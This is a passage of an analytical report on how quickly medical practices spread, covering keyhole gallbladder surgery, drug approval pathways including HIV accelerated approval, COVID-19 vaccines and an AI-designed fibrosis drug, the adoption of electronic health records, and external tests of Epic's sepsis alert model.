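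Schmidtke and colleagues conclude that decision-makers respond to all the evidence together rather than to single trials. This seems right for the varicose veins and the arteries, but it is less convincing for the knees, where the trend started before the results. The interviews are also open to doubt, because people asked to explain a graph can usually find a reason. In an earlier study of three trials on broken bones, members of the same team found that use of the better treatment rose before publication in two cases. In the third, surgeons kept operating although the trial favoured a less invasive option.

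In all six cases, their interviewees said the strength of the evidence helped adoption, and in five they said it was also an obstacle. In the sixth, the stroke trial, no interviewee considered the evidence a problem, but hospitals still took eight years to act.

### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

Until the late 1980s, surgeons removed a gallbladder through an incision several inches long. In the keyhole version, laparoscopic cholecystectomy, they make a few half-inch cuts, insert a camera and long instruments, and work from a video screen. The German surgeon Erich Mühe performed the first reported operation in 1985 (Anwar and Pappas, 2026, *A History of Cholecystectomy*), and American surgeons began in 1988. Tang (2020), in *Technological Change in "Ordinary Medicine"*, dates the first academic journal article on the procedure to 1989.

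Chung and Broughan (1992), in *The phenomenal growth of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, assumed that 2 to 5 percent of American gallbladder removals in 1990 were laparoscopic. By early 1992, 81 percent of general surgeons had adopted the method, according to a national survey in *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995). The statement from a US National Institutes of Health conference that September, *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1992), put the laparoscopic share of gallbladder removals at "probably about 80 percent".

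If the laparoscopic share of gallbladder removals rose along a logistic curve from 2–5 percent in 1990 to 80 percent in 1992, it reached 50 percent about a year and a half after the 1990 estimate and took about a year to climb from 10 to 50 percent. The 80 percent may be too high. *National Trends in the Adoption of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy over 7 Years* (Dua, Aziz and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 1999 the share was 84 percent among patients under 50, but only 73 percent among those aged 50 to 64 and 60 percent among those 80 and over. Even if the true figure for 1992 was 60 percent, the share reached half within two years of the 1990 estimate, about three years after the first journal article.

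Balas and Boren's method would give a delay of roughly zero, or a negative one. Anwar and Pappas report that the first randomised trial to show better results from the keyhole operation came out in 1992, when most surgeons were already performing it. Trials had become hard to run because patients refused to join or dropped out when they were assigned the old operation, and many surgeons considered the question settled. NIH doubted that anyone would carry out a large trial. Later trials favoured the keyhole operation, but most surgeons had adopted it before that evidence existed.

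The rapid uptake of keyhole gallbladder surgery harmed some patients. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993) reports a survey of 77,604 operations, in which surgeons injured the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, in 0.6 percent of cases. Thirty-three patients died, 18 of them from injuries during the operation. Tang gives the NIH comparison as up to 1 duct injury in 200 keyhole operations against 1 in 500 open ones. *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bernard and Hartman, 1993) describes seven unusual and severe cases that alarmed New York State's health department, which then estimated that serious injuries might be 15 times as common as in open surgery. These ratios differ partly because they count different injuries. All of them rely on voluntary or incomplete reports, and the NIH panel noticed that hospitals with low published injury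 rates were also receiving patients injured by surgeons elsewhere.

The injuries were concentrated among beginners. Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures* describes a study of more than 8,000 operations in which researchers estimated, from only 15 duct injuries, that 90 percent of such injuries would occur in a surgeon's first 30 cases. A Belgian survey found a duct injury rate of 1.3 percent for surgeons with fewer than 50 cases and 0.35 percent for more experienced surgeons.

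*Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) reports that the death rate per gallbladder removal fell by a third between 1989 and 1992, from 0.84 to 0.56 percent. But the number of operations per resident rose by 28 percent, and total deaths did not change significantly. The easier laparoscopic operation attracted people who would previously have lived with their gallstones, so the later patients were probably healthier, which would account for some of the fall in the death rate.

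### What went with speed

In these cases, strong evidence was neither necessary nor sufficient for quick adoption. The sample is small, and the gallbladder operation is famous because it was exceptional, so many other poorly tested procedures were presumably never widely adopted. Still, other differences between the cases probably mattered more than the quality of the trials.

One factor in uptake is whether the person making the decision can see the benefit. This may explain why doctors gave lidocaine after heart attacks without any evidence for it, but were slow to use clot-dissolving drugs, which trials supported. Lidocaine suppresses irregular heartbeats, and a doctor can see this on a heart monitor. Clot-dissolving drugs prevent some deaths, but a doctor can't tell which survivors would otherwise have died, while the drugs' main danger, serious bleeding, is easy to see. Suppose a drug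 cuts deaths from 12 to 10 in every 100 patients. A doctor who treats 50 heart attacks a year will see one fewer death a year on average, which is impossible to distinguish from chance.

The gallbladder operation's benefits were also easier to see than its harms. Every surgeon could see that patients went home after one or two days instead of five and recovered in one or two weeks instead of three to six. At a bile duct injury rate of 0.6 percent, a surgeon has about a three in four chance of doing 50 operations without causing such an injury. The kneecap trial lacked these advantages, since patients felt no better and the savings came years later and went to someone else.

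Payment also mattered. *Cohort cholecystectomies in the Brazilian public system* reports that keyhole operations made up 24 percent of gallbladder removals in the public health system in 2012, compared with an estimated 90 percent under private health plans in 2010. Brazilian surgeons had performed the operation since 1990, so doctors in both systems had the same evidence for two decades, but the public system made it available only in 2008. Privately insured patients are richer and use different hospitals, which may explain some of the 66-point gap, but probably not all of it. In the United States, the keyhole operation cost no more than the open one, and gallbladder removal was the most common operation that general surgeons did. Surgeons who didn't learn the keyhole method risked losing referrals.

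American patients also asked for the operation. Hospitals and surgeons advertised it, newspapers covered it, and Chung and Broughan considered patient demand the main cause of its spread. English patients with acid reflux had a cheap drug and general practitioners who saw no reason to refer them. The trial evidence for reflux surgery was better than anything the gallbladder surgeons had in 1990, but few of the patients who would have benefited asked for it.

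A need for training delays a technology only where somebody enforces it. Hanney and colleagues found that a shortage of therapists had held up talking treatments in the British health service for years. Keyhole gallbladder surgery also required skills that most general surgeons lacked, but it spread anyway because no widespread rules stopped a surgeon from starting after a course of two or three days. In *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, an American Medical Association assessment from 1991, 35 of 40 panellists wanted surgeons to practise on animals and then operate under an expert's supervision. New York set out training requirements in 1992, too late to slow adoption much. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese comparison in which surgeons who trained with ten supervised operations later had major complications in 0.5 percent of cases, against 2 percent for those who trained with two. If hospitals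 had required ten from the start, the operation would have spread more slowly and injured fewer people.

The number of separate decisions a practice requires may matter most. A surgeon who has learned the keyhole method and bought the instruments will normally use it on every suitable patient, so one choice covers hundreds of operations. Mammography needs a new decision from each woman every year or two, and usually an appointment, a referral and somebody to pay. The stroke nurses had to put the tube back each time a patient pulled it out. Advice to quit smoking is an exception. It was among the quickest practices to spread even though doctors must repeat it with every smoker, but it takes only a minute. The decisions an AI tool requires can be counted before any uptake data exist. A hospital may buy a program once, but if each doctor must choose to open it for each patient, its use across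 patients is likely to look more like that of a screening test.

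## Drugs: how approval rules change the delay

Surgeons could start removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery without anyone's permission, but a company needs a regulator's permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it. In most rich countries, it must then persuade a payer to cover the cost. Regulators record the dates of their decisions, so for drugs it is easier than in any other part of medicine to see how much of a delay comes from the rules. Governments have also changed the rules in emergencies, notably for HIV and COVID-19.

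### From first human test to public funding

Human testing normally has three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and dose. In Phase II, they give it to a modest number of patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then sends the evidence to a regulator.

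No single study follows the same drugs from trials to payment, so the table below combines several. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the trial phases, and *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino, 2024) gives the American review time. Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) gives the time at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The wait for payment comes from *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines* (2026), a survey by EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation.

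| Stage | Duration | Which drugs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 2011–2020 | *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 2011–2020 | *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 2011–2020 | *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 244 days | Rare-disease drugs approved 2020–2023 | Demirci and colleagues |
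| Review by the EMA | 448 days | New drugs approved in 2025 | Swissmedic |
| European authorisation to availability in a country | 532 days | Drugs authorised 2021–2024 | EFPIA |

Companies spend far longer gathering evidence than regulators spend reviewing it. For the rare-disease drugs, trials took 7.2 years and FDA's review took eight months, about 8 percent of the total. The three trial phases lasted 5.4, 5.4 and 2.7 years, which add up to 13.5 years. Much of the difference between that sum and the 7.2 years comes from overlap between the phases.

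The newest median for the whole path is longer, at 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies, and one of its executives gives 8.9 years for 2024 and 9.7 for 2023 in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The increase of more than a year from 2024 to 2025 probably has a lot to do with which drugs happened to finish. But enrolling patients also took longer, 16.3 months against 14.9, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Companies use those gaps to decide whether to continue and to prepare the next trial, so better management could probably shorten them.

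FDA reviews take about as long as the deadlines allow. The agency met its deadline for 96 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2025, according to its report *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Pink Sheet (2026), a trade publication, found that median review times matched the deadlines. FDA has started a voucher programme meant to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Even the largest saving, 11 months, would shorten a ten-year path by only about 9 percent. The first product to benefit was an old antibiotic returning to the market, so the programme's effect on new drugs is not yet known.

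Patients outside the United States often wait for the company to apply for approval. For drugs that Switzerland approved in 2025, companies had applied to Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, a median of 569 days after their first application elsewhere, usually to the FDA. Swissmedic then took 413 days. The gap before applying was 670 days in Canada and 807 in Japan. A faster regulator in any of these countries would shorten only the smaller part of the wait.

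After approval, the median wait for a drug to become available in Europe is 532 days, ranging from 56 days in Germany to 1,201 in Romania, although almost all of these drugs received the same authorisation on the same day across countries. *How long are patients WAITing for new treatments?* (2026), from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, explains that the wait ends when a public system recommends or funds the drug. A drug still waiting has no end date and counts as unavailable. On average, only 44 percent of the drugs were available in a given country, so the real wait is longer than the published one. EFPIA wants governments to spend more on drugs, so its explanations call for more caution than its dates.

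### What FDA waived for HIV

In the mid-1980s AIDS usually killed people within a few years of diagnosis, and patients argued that waiting for full evidence was more dangerous than taking an unproven drug. The first patient received AZT, the first HIV drug, in July 1985. A Phase II trial with 282 patients stopped early in September 1986, after 19 people on placebo and one on AZT had died. FDA reviewed AZT in three and a half months and approved it without a Phase III trial in March 1987, 20 months after the first patient received it. In 1988 FDA made this faster path a general procedure for life-threatening diseases. If a company agreed on the trial design with the agency early, good Phase II data could be enough for approval, according to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*.

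FDA approved didanosine (ddI) in October 1991 on weaker evidence than it had for AZT, whose trial had counted deaths. BioWorld reported at the time that the agency relied on Phase I safety trials, very early Phase II data and a rise in CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The CD4 count was a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for survival or illness, and nobody yet knew whether a rise in it meant that patients would live longer. The review took 180 days instead of the usual 20 months or more. In December 1992 FDA made the approach a formal rule, called accelerated approval. Under this rule, a company may sell a drug on surrogate evidence while it runs further trials to confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail.

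How much time this saved depends on the comparison. Stavudine, another HIV drug, received accelerated approval in June 1994 and full approval in December 1995, so the rule brought its sale forward by 18 months. *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* (Ward, Hammond and colleagues, 2015) cites American figures for the time drugs spent in trials before the company applied for approval. In the 1980s this was 2.3 years for HIV drugs and 4.2 years for other drugs against infections. The 2.3-year figure must rest on very few drugs, since FDA's list of HIV antivirals has only AZT before 1991. By the 2000s the times were 5.0 and 6.6 years. The saving had shrunk a little, from 1.9 years to 1.6, but HIV trials now took longer than trials of the other drugs had in the 1980s.

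Ward and colleagues found the same lengthening in Britain. Trials of antiviral drugs licensed in 1981–1992 took an average of 42 months, compared with 78 months for those licensed in 2004–2014, while the regulator's review time showed no trend. They attribute the increase to more complex trials, partly a response to regulators' demands, which suggests that regulation can lengthen development considerably even when review takes no longer.

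Many patients received drugs before approval. Under programmes that let doctors give unapproved drugs to people with no alternative, more than 21,000 people received ddI between 1989 and 1991, and over 29,000 received lamivudine before its approval in 1995. If the delay ends when the first few thousand patients are treated outside a trial, it ended before these drugs were approved.

Activists later disagreed about whether waiving evidence had been the best way to save time. Treatment Action Group, an American organisation that campaigns on HIV research, argued that a much larger ddI trial would have shown whether the drug had a clinical benefit in six months instead of three years. This is plausible, because deaths and illnesses accumulate faster in a larger trial. But it would have needed thousands of patients willing to have their treatment assigned at random, and many were refusing this.

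Drugs given accelerated approval can stay on the market for years before their benefit is confirmed. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) followed 57 approvals outside cancer between 1992 and 2018, 23 of them for HIV. The median wait for full approval was 53 months. Nine confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, but the FDA withdrew only one approval as a result, more than 11 years after granting it. In HIV, even the confirmatory trials mostly relied on laboratory measures, with three quarters using them. This worked well because the amount of virus in the blood, or viral load, proved to be a reliable predictor of illness and death. In other diseases, surrogate measures have misled regulators. An AI developer seeking accelerated approval would need a test score that predicts results with real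 patients as well as viral load does in HIV.

The FDA now has four programmes for speeding up drugs for serious conditions, and 72 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2025 used at least one. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) compared 340 approvals from 2015 to 2022. It left out priority review, which shortens only the FDA's review of the application. Drugs in at least one of the other three programmes took a median of 7.0 years from the start of human testing to approval, against 8.3 for drugs in none of the three. Some drugs in these programmes may have moved quickly anyway, so the rules may account for less than the 1.3-year difference.

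### COVID-19 vaccines and dexamethasone

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna first gave its vaccine to a volunteer on 16 March, and Pfizer and BioNTech did so on 23 April. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a viral protein, so the developers could design them from the sequence without growing the virus. Both large trials began on 27 July. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December, three weeks after the application and 11 months after the sequence was released, and Moderna's a week later. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that human testing of the Pfizer vaccine took eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infections at the EMA.

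Pfizer and Moderna sped up their Covid vaccines by removing the waiting between steps, but they still ran Phase III trials. About 43,000 people joined Pfizer's trial, far more than in most drug trials. Pfizer ran its phases as one continuous trial, and Moderna began human tests while animal studies were still under way. Regulators read data as it arrived. Manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have thrown them away if the trials had failed. The American government paid for much of Moderna's development and promised Pfizer 1.95 billion dollars for 100 million doses if FDA authorised them. Without such support, an ordinary company would be reckless to build a factory for a drug that has a good chance of failing.

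Some steps had a minimum length. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second. The researchers also had to wait for people to catch the disease. In the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. With a tenth as much infection, the same volunteers would have taken roughly ten times as long to produce that many cases. The trial was fast because the epidemic produced cases quickly, and no change of rules could make that happen for a slow disease.

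The emergency authorisation also required less evidence than full approval, which the Pfizer vaccine received in August 2021. The 11 months exclude earlier research. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that made mRNA usable in people, so counting from that paper gives 15 years. The shorter figure shows how quickly companies can turn a working method into a product when funding is available and regulators are ready to authorise it.

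People got COVID-19 vaccines soon after authorisation because governments bought the doses and gave them away. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by 25 May 2021, five and a half months after the first authorisation, whereas the HPV vaccine took 14 years from its trial to reach 50% use.

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used since the late 1950s, needed no new approval. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and announced on 16 June that the drug cut deaths by about a third among COVID-19 patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those on oxygen. The chief medical officers wrote to British hospitals the same day. In ISARIC, a study that collected records from hospitals across the country, about 27 percent of patients on oxygen had received steroids in the week before the announcement. By January 2021 the share was between 75 and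 80 percent, so use passed half less than seven months after the result. It helped that hospitals already stocked the drug, that many had taken part in the trial, and that use started at 27 percent.

### Approved, proven and still rare

Sacubitril/valsartan, sold as Entresto, is a heart failure pill that went through the ordinary stages. Its Phase III trial compared it with enalapril, the standard drug, in about 8,400 patients, and stopped early because the benefit was clear. Over a median follow-up of 27 months, 17.0 percent of patients on the new drug died, against 19.8 percent on enalapril. The results came out in August 2014. The FDA gave the drug a priority review without waiving any of the required evidence, and approved it in July 2015.

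In the year after approval, American hospitals in a national heart failure registry prescribed the drug to 2.3 percent of suitable patients at discharge. In CHAMP-HF, a registry of outpatient clinics that enrolled patients from late 2015 to 2017, about 13 percent of eligible patients were taking it, so uptake was still far below half three years after a convincing trial.

Like the two drugs in the case histories of Hanney and colleagues, sacubitril/valsartan needed no new staff. But it cost about $4,500 a year, while enalapril cost a few dollars a month, and insurers often made doctors request permission before they would pay. American guidelines recommended it only in May 2016. Patients also had to stop their old drug for 36 hours before starting the new one, and many felt stable on the old one. As with clot-dissolving drugs, the benefit was too small for a single doctor to notice. Dexamethasone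 had a similar kind of evidence behind it but faced almost none of these obstacles.

### Drugs designed with AI

AI has made the work before human trials much faster. The example furthest along in development is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The planned dates below are the company's, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

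| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 |
| Company chooses the molecule to develop | 2021 |
| Phase I begins | 2022 |
| Phase IIa begins in China | April 2023 |
| First Phase IIa results | 2024 |
| Company announces first Phase III patient | 9 September 2026 |
| Last patient enrolled | November 2028 (planned) |
| Phase III results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Application | March 2030 (planned) |
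| Approval | September 2030 (planned) |

Insilico took roughly 18 months to get from the target to the molecule, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The usual industry estimate for that work is about four and a half years, so AI may have saved three years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the molecule is chosen "you're moving with the speed of traffic." If everything goes to plan, the whole process will still take almost 11 years.

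Nearly two years passed between Insilico's first Phase IIa results and its first Phase III patient, longer than it took to find the target and design the drug. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported an earlier plan to start Phase III in the second half of 2025. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped a larger Phase II trial in China. That saved time but left less evidence to support the final trial. The best Phase IIa result, an average gain of 98.4 millilitres in the amount of air patients could breathe out, came from 18 people over 12 weeks, so Phase III could easily disappoint.

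Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Four years matches the company's plan and is close to the median of 4.2 years between the start of Phase III and approval in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, though that figure covers only nine companies and a different kind of drug. The plan allows 26 months to enrol 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics, or one patient per site every four months. It allows another 22 months to complete the last patient's 52 weeks of treatment, analyse the results, prepare the application and wait for the regulator. Three years looks difficult because it would leave 14 months for enrolment, in a rare disease for which FDA approved a competing drug, nerandomilast, in 2025.

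AI could shorten trials by speeding up enrolment. Companies already use it to search medical records for suitable patients and pick hospitals likely to recruit well, as well as to set up trials and handle data. If AI halved rentosertib's enrolment time, approval would come 13 months earlier, in August 2029. The trial would still need 52 weeks of treatment, because it has to show what happens to patients' lungs over a year.

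Trials across the industry show no sign yet of getting faster. The 2025 median of 10 years equals the longest of the past decade. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, does report that 75 percent of small companies' AI-developed drugs succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. In Phase II the two groups did equally well, and too few AI-developed drugs have reached Phase III to compare. The sample is small, and IQVIA sells services to these companies. If the advantage is real, a company would need to start fewer drugs for each one that reaches patients, which would lower the cost of a success, but the successful drug would spend just as long in trials.

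## Electronic health records and a sepsis alert: earlier software in hospitals

Two kinds of software spread through American hospitals at very different speeds. Most hospital software needs no clinical trial and costs almost nothing to copy, which could help it spread much faster than a drug. Yet electronic health records, which replaced paper charts, took about four decades to reach half of hospitals. A program that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reached hundreds of hospitals within about three years because it came with records software they had already installed.

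### Four decades of electronic records

A few hospitals were building electronic records by the late 1960s. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City had one of the first, and the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis began building its own in 1972. In a small trial published in 1976, Indianapolis doctors acted on about half of the problems in their patients' records when the computer printed a reminder, and on about a fifth when it did not. This is probably the closest thing to a landmark trial for electronic records.

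In 2008 only about 9 percent of American general hospitals had even a "basic" electronic record, which had to include doctors' and nurses' notes among other functions. About three-quarters of hospitals already had electronic laboratory and X-ray reports, but a hospital with computerised test results and handwritten notes counted as having no electronic record. Fewer than one in five had doctors ordering drugs by computer throughout the hospital.

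Congress then offered hospitals money through the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009. In 2011 the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid began paying hospitals that used an approved system in specified ways. From 2015, Medicare penalised hospitals that did not meet the requirements, according to AJMC, a journal of managed care. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the cost of the whole programme, which also covered other providers, at $27 billion. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that acute care hospitals received $21 billion, or roughly $5 million each.

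The share of hospitals with a basic electronic record rose from 16 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2012 and 84 percent in 2015, when 96 percent had a system that met federal standards. Uptake passed 50 percent around the end of 2012, 36 years after the Indianapolis trial but less than four years after the HITECH Act. On a logistic curve, the growth rate was about 0.29 a year between 2008 and 2010 and 0.67 between 2010 and 2015. Uptake would take nearly eight years to rise from 10 to 50 percent at the first rate and a little over three at the second.

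### What the payments changed

Computers were getting cheaper and better during those years, so some of the acceleration might have happened without the payments. To isolate the payments' effect, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared short-term acute care hospitals, which could claim the money, with hospitals that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. The figures below come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

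| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption, 2008–2010 | Yearly rise in adoption, 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

The difference between the two changes, 7.8 points a year, is the estimated effect of the payments. This estimate is right only if adoption in both groups would have sped up by the same number of points without the money. That is doubtful, because the ineligible hospitals had barely started and yearly gains are small at the bottom of an S-curve. The eligible hospitals were just entering the steep part, so their adoption would probably have sped up more in any case, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, since ineligible hospitals could buy products that vendors had improved for the subsidised market.

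On a rough estimate, half of eligible hospitals had a basic electronic record three or four years earlier than they would have without the federal payments. If the hospitals had stayed on their 2008–2010 adoption curve, half would have had one by about 2016. Health Data Management therefore goes too far in reporting the study as showing that adoption would not have occurred without the money.

### Costs other than copying

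A vendor can copy a records program for nothing, but the hospital still has to buy it, adapt it to each department, connect it to the laboratory and pharmacy, and maintain it. In a 2008 survey of hospitals without electronic records, the barriers cited included lack of capital (74 percent), maintenance costs (44 percent), and uncertainty about whether the system would pay for itself (32 percent). Part of the problem was that insurers saved money when a hospital avoided a duplicate test, while the hospital paid for the computers.

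Doctors' resistance was a problem for 36 percent of the hospitals without electronic records. An electronic record changes how a doctor writes every order and note, and early versions were often slower than writing by hand. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles switched off a new $34 million ordering system in 2003, after a few months, because doctors complained that it took too much time. Hospitals also had to take nurses and doctors off the wards for training, and many treated fewer patients during the first weeks. About 30 percent of the hospitals without records said they couldn't find enough staff with computing expertise.

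Exchanging data between hospitals has been even harder. Vendors stored the same information in different ways, and hospitals had little reason to make it easy for patients to move to a competitor. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) still includes questions about "persistent challenges" in exchange, 16 years after the HITECH Act. Small and rural hospitals also fell behind in adopting electronic records, according to AJMC.

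These obstacles are more like the shortage of therapists that delayed talking treatments in Britain than anything that delays a drug. They also explain why subsidies worked, because the government could help pay for everything else hospitals needed to use the software, though it could not have made the software cheaper to copy.

### A sepsis alert at no extra charge

By the late 2010s, a company that already supplied a hospital's records software could add a new program without most of these costs. Epic Systems, whose records software 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's age, vital signs, test results, medicines and other recorded data. When the score passes a level the hospital has chosen, an alert appears in the record. The hospital didn't have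 to buy equipment or train staff to use a new screen, and the records system already held the data.

Epic also encouraged adoption by not charging for the model. Its "honor roll" program paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic responded that the program was voluntary and that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis model. Hospitals also had their own strong motive, since sepsis is a leading cause of hospital deaths and the government judges them on how they handle it.

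No regulator had to approve the model before hospitals switched it on. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems and given customers an information sheet with accuracy figures. Researchers at one regional health system had posted a preprint about its accuracy in 2019, but no journal had published an outside test. Michigan researchers who later tested the model attributed its spread to easy integration with the records and loose federal regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. By contrast, Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins University, announced in May 2026 that the FDA had cleared its rival sepsis tool, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

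### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test of the sepsis alert in June 2021. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital over ten months in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

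At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine 8 to 15 patients to find one case, depending on the method of counting. If they re-examined patients at every alert to catch sepsis in the next four hours, that number would have risen to 109.

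An alert is most useful when staff have not yet noticed the illness. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics and missed about 680 others like them, so it flagged roughly a fifth of the patients for whom a warning might have mattered.

According to Singh, the two sets of figures differ because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way learns to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than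 guessing, when they counted only scores from before staff had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. It said that the researchers had set the alert level low, which would tend to produce more false alarms. According to MedCity News (2021), it also complained that they had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The first objection is weak, because moving the alert level changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms but not the AUROC. The second is fairer, but it implies that the model needed local work that many hospitals may not have done.

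Epic's better argument was that accuracy and benefit are different things. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which deaths from sepsis fell after the hospitals introduced the alert. Healthcare Innovation gives the fall as 4 percent and Becker's as 22 percent, which could both be right if the death rate fell by 4 percentage points from about 18 percent. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of anything else the hospitals did about sepsis at the time. A randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland provided stronger evidence, finding that the alert led to faster antibiotic treatment. The alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the trial tested a new way of working along with the model, and even a mediocre alert may help if staff are ready to act on it.

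Epic had started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Version 2 replaces the earlier statistical method with a large set of decision trees and uses a widely accepted definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

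Outside researchers have since tested both versions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing the scores to staff.

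| Test | Version | Visits or stays | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues, before treatment | 1 | 77,582 | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, within six hours of an alert | 1 | 145,885 | not given | 15% | 8% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
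| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The studies used different definitions and alert levels, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But Wong, Currey and colleagues scored the same patients with both versions, and version 1 reached only 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 is clearly better, but it still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, and none of these studies measured whether it saves lives.

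The result also depends on the hospital. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so copying another system's threshold could produce too many alerts or too few. All four health systems had trained the model on their own data, so the study can't show how it performs without local training.

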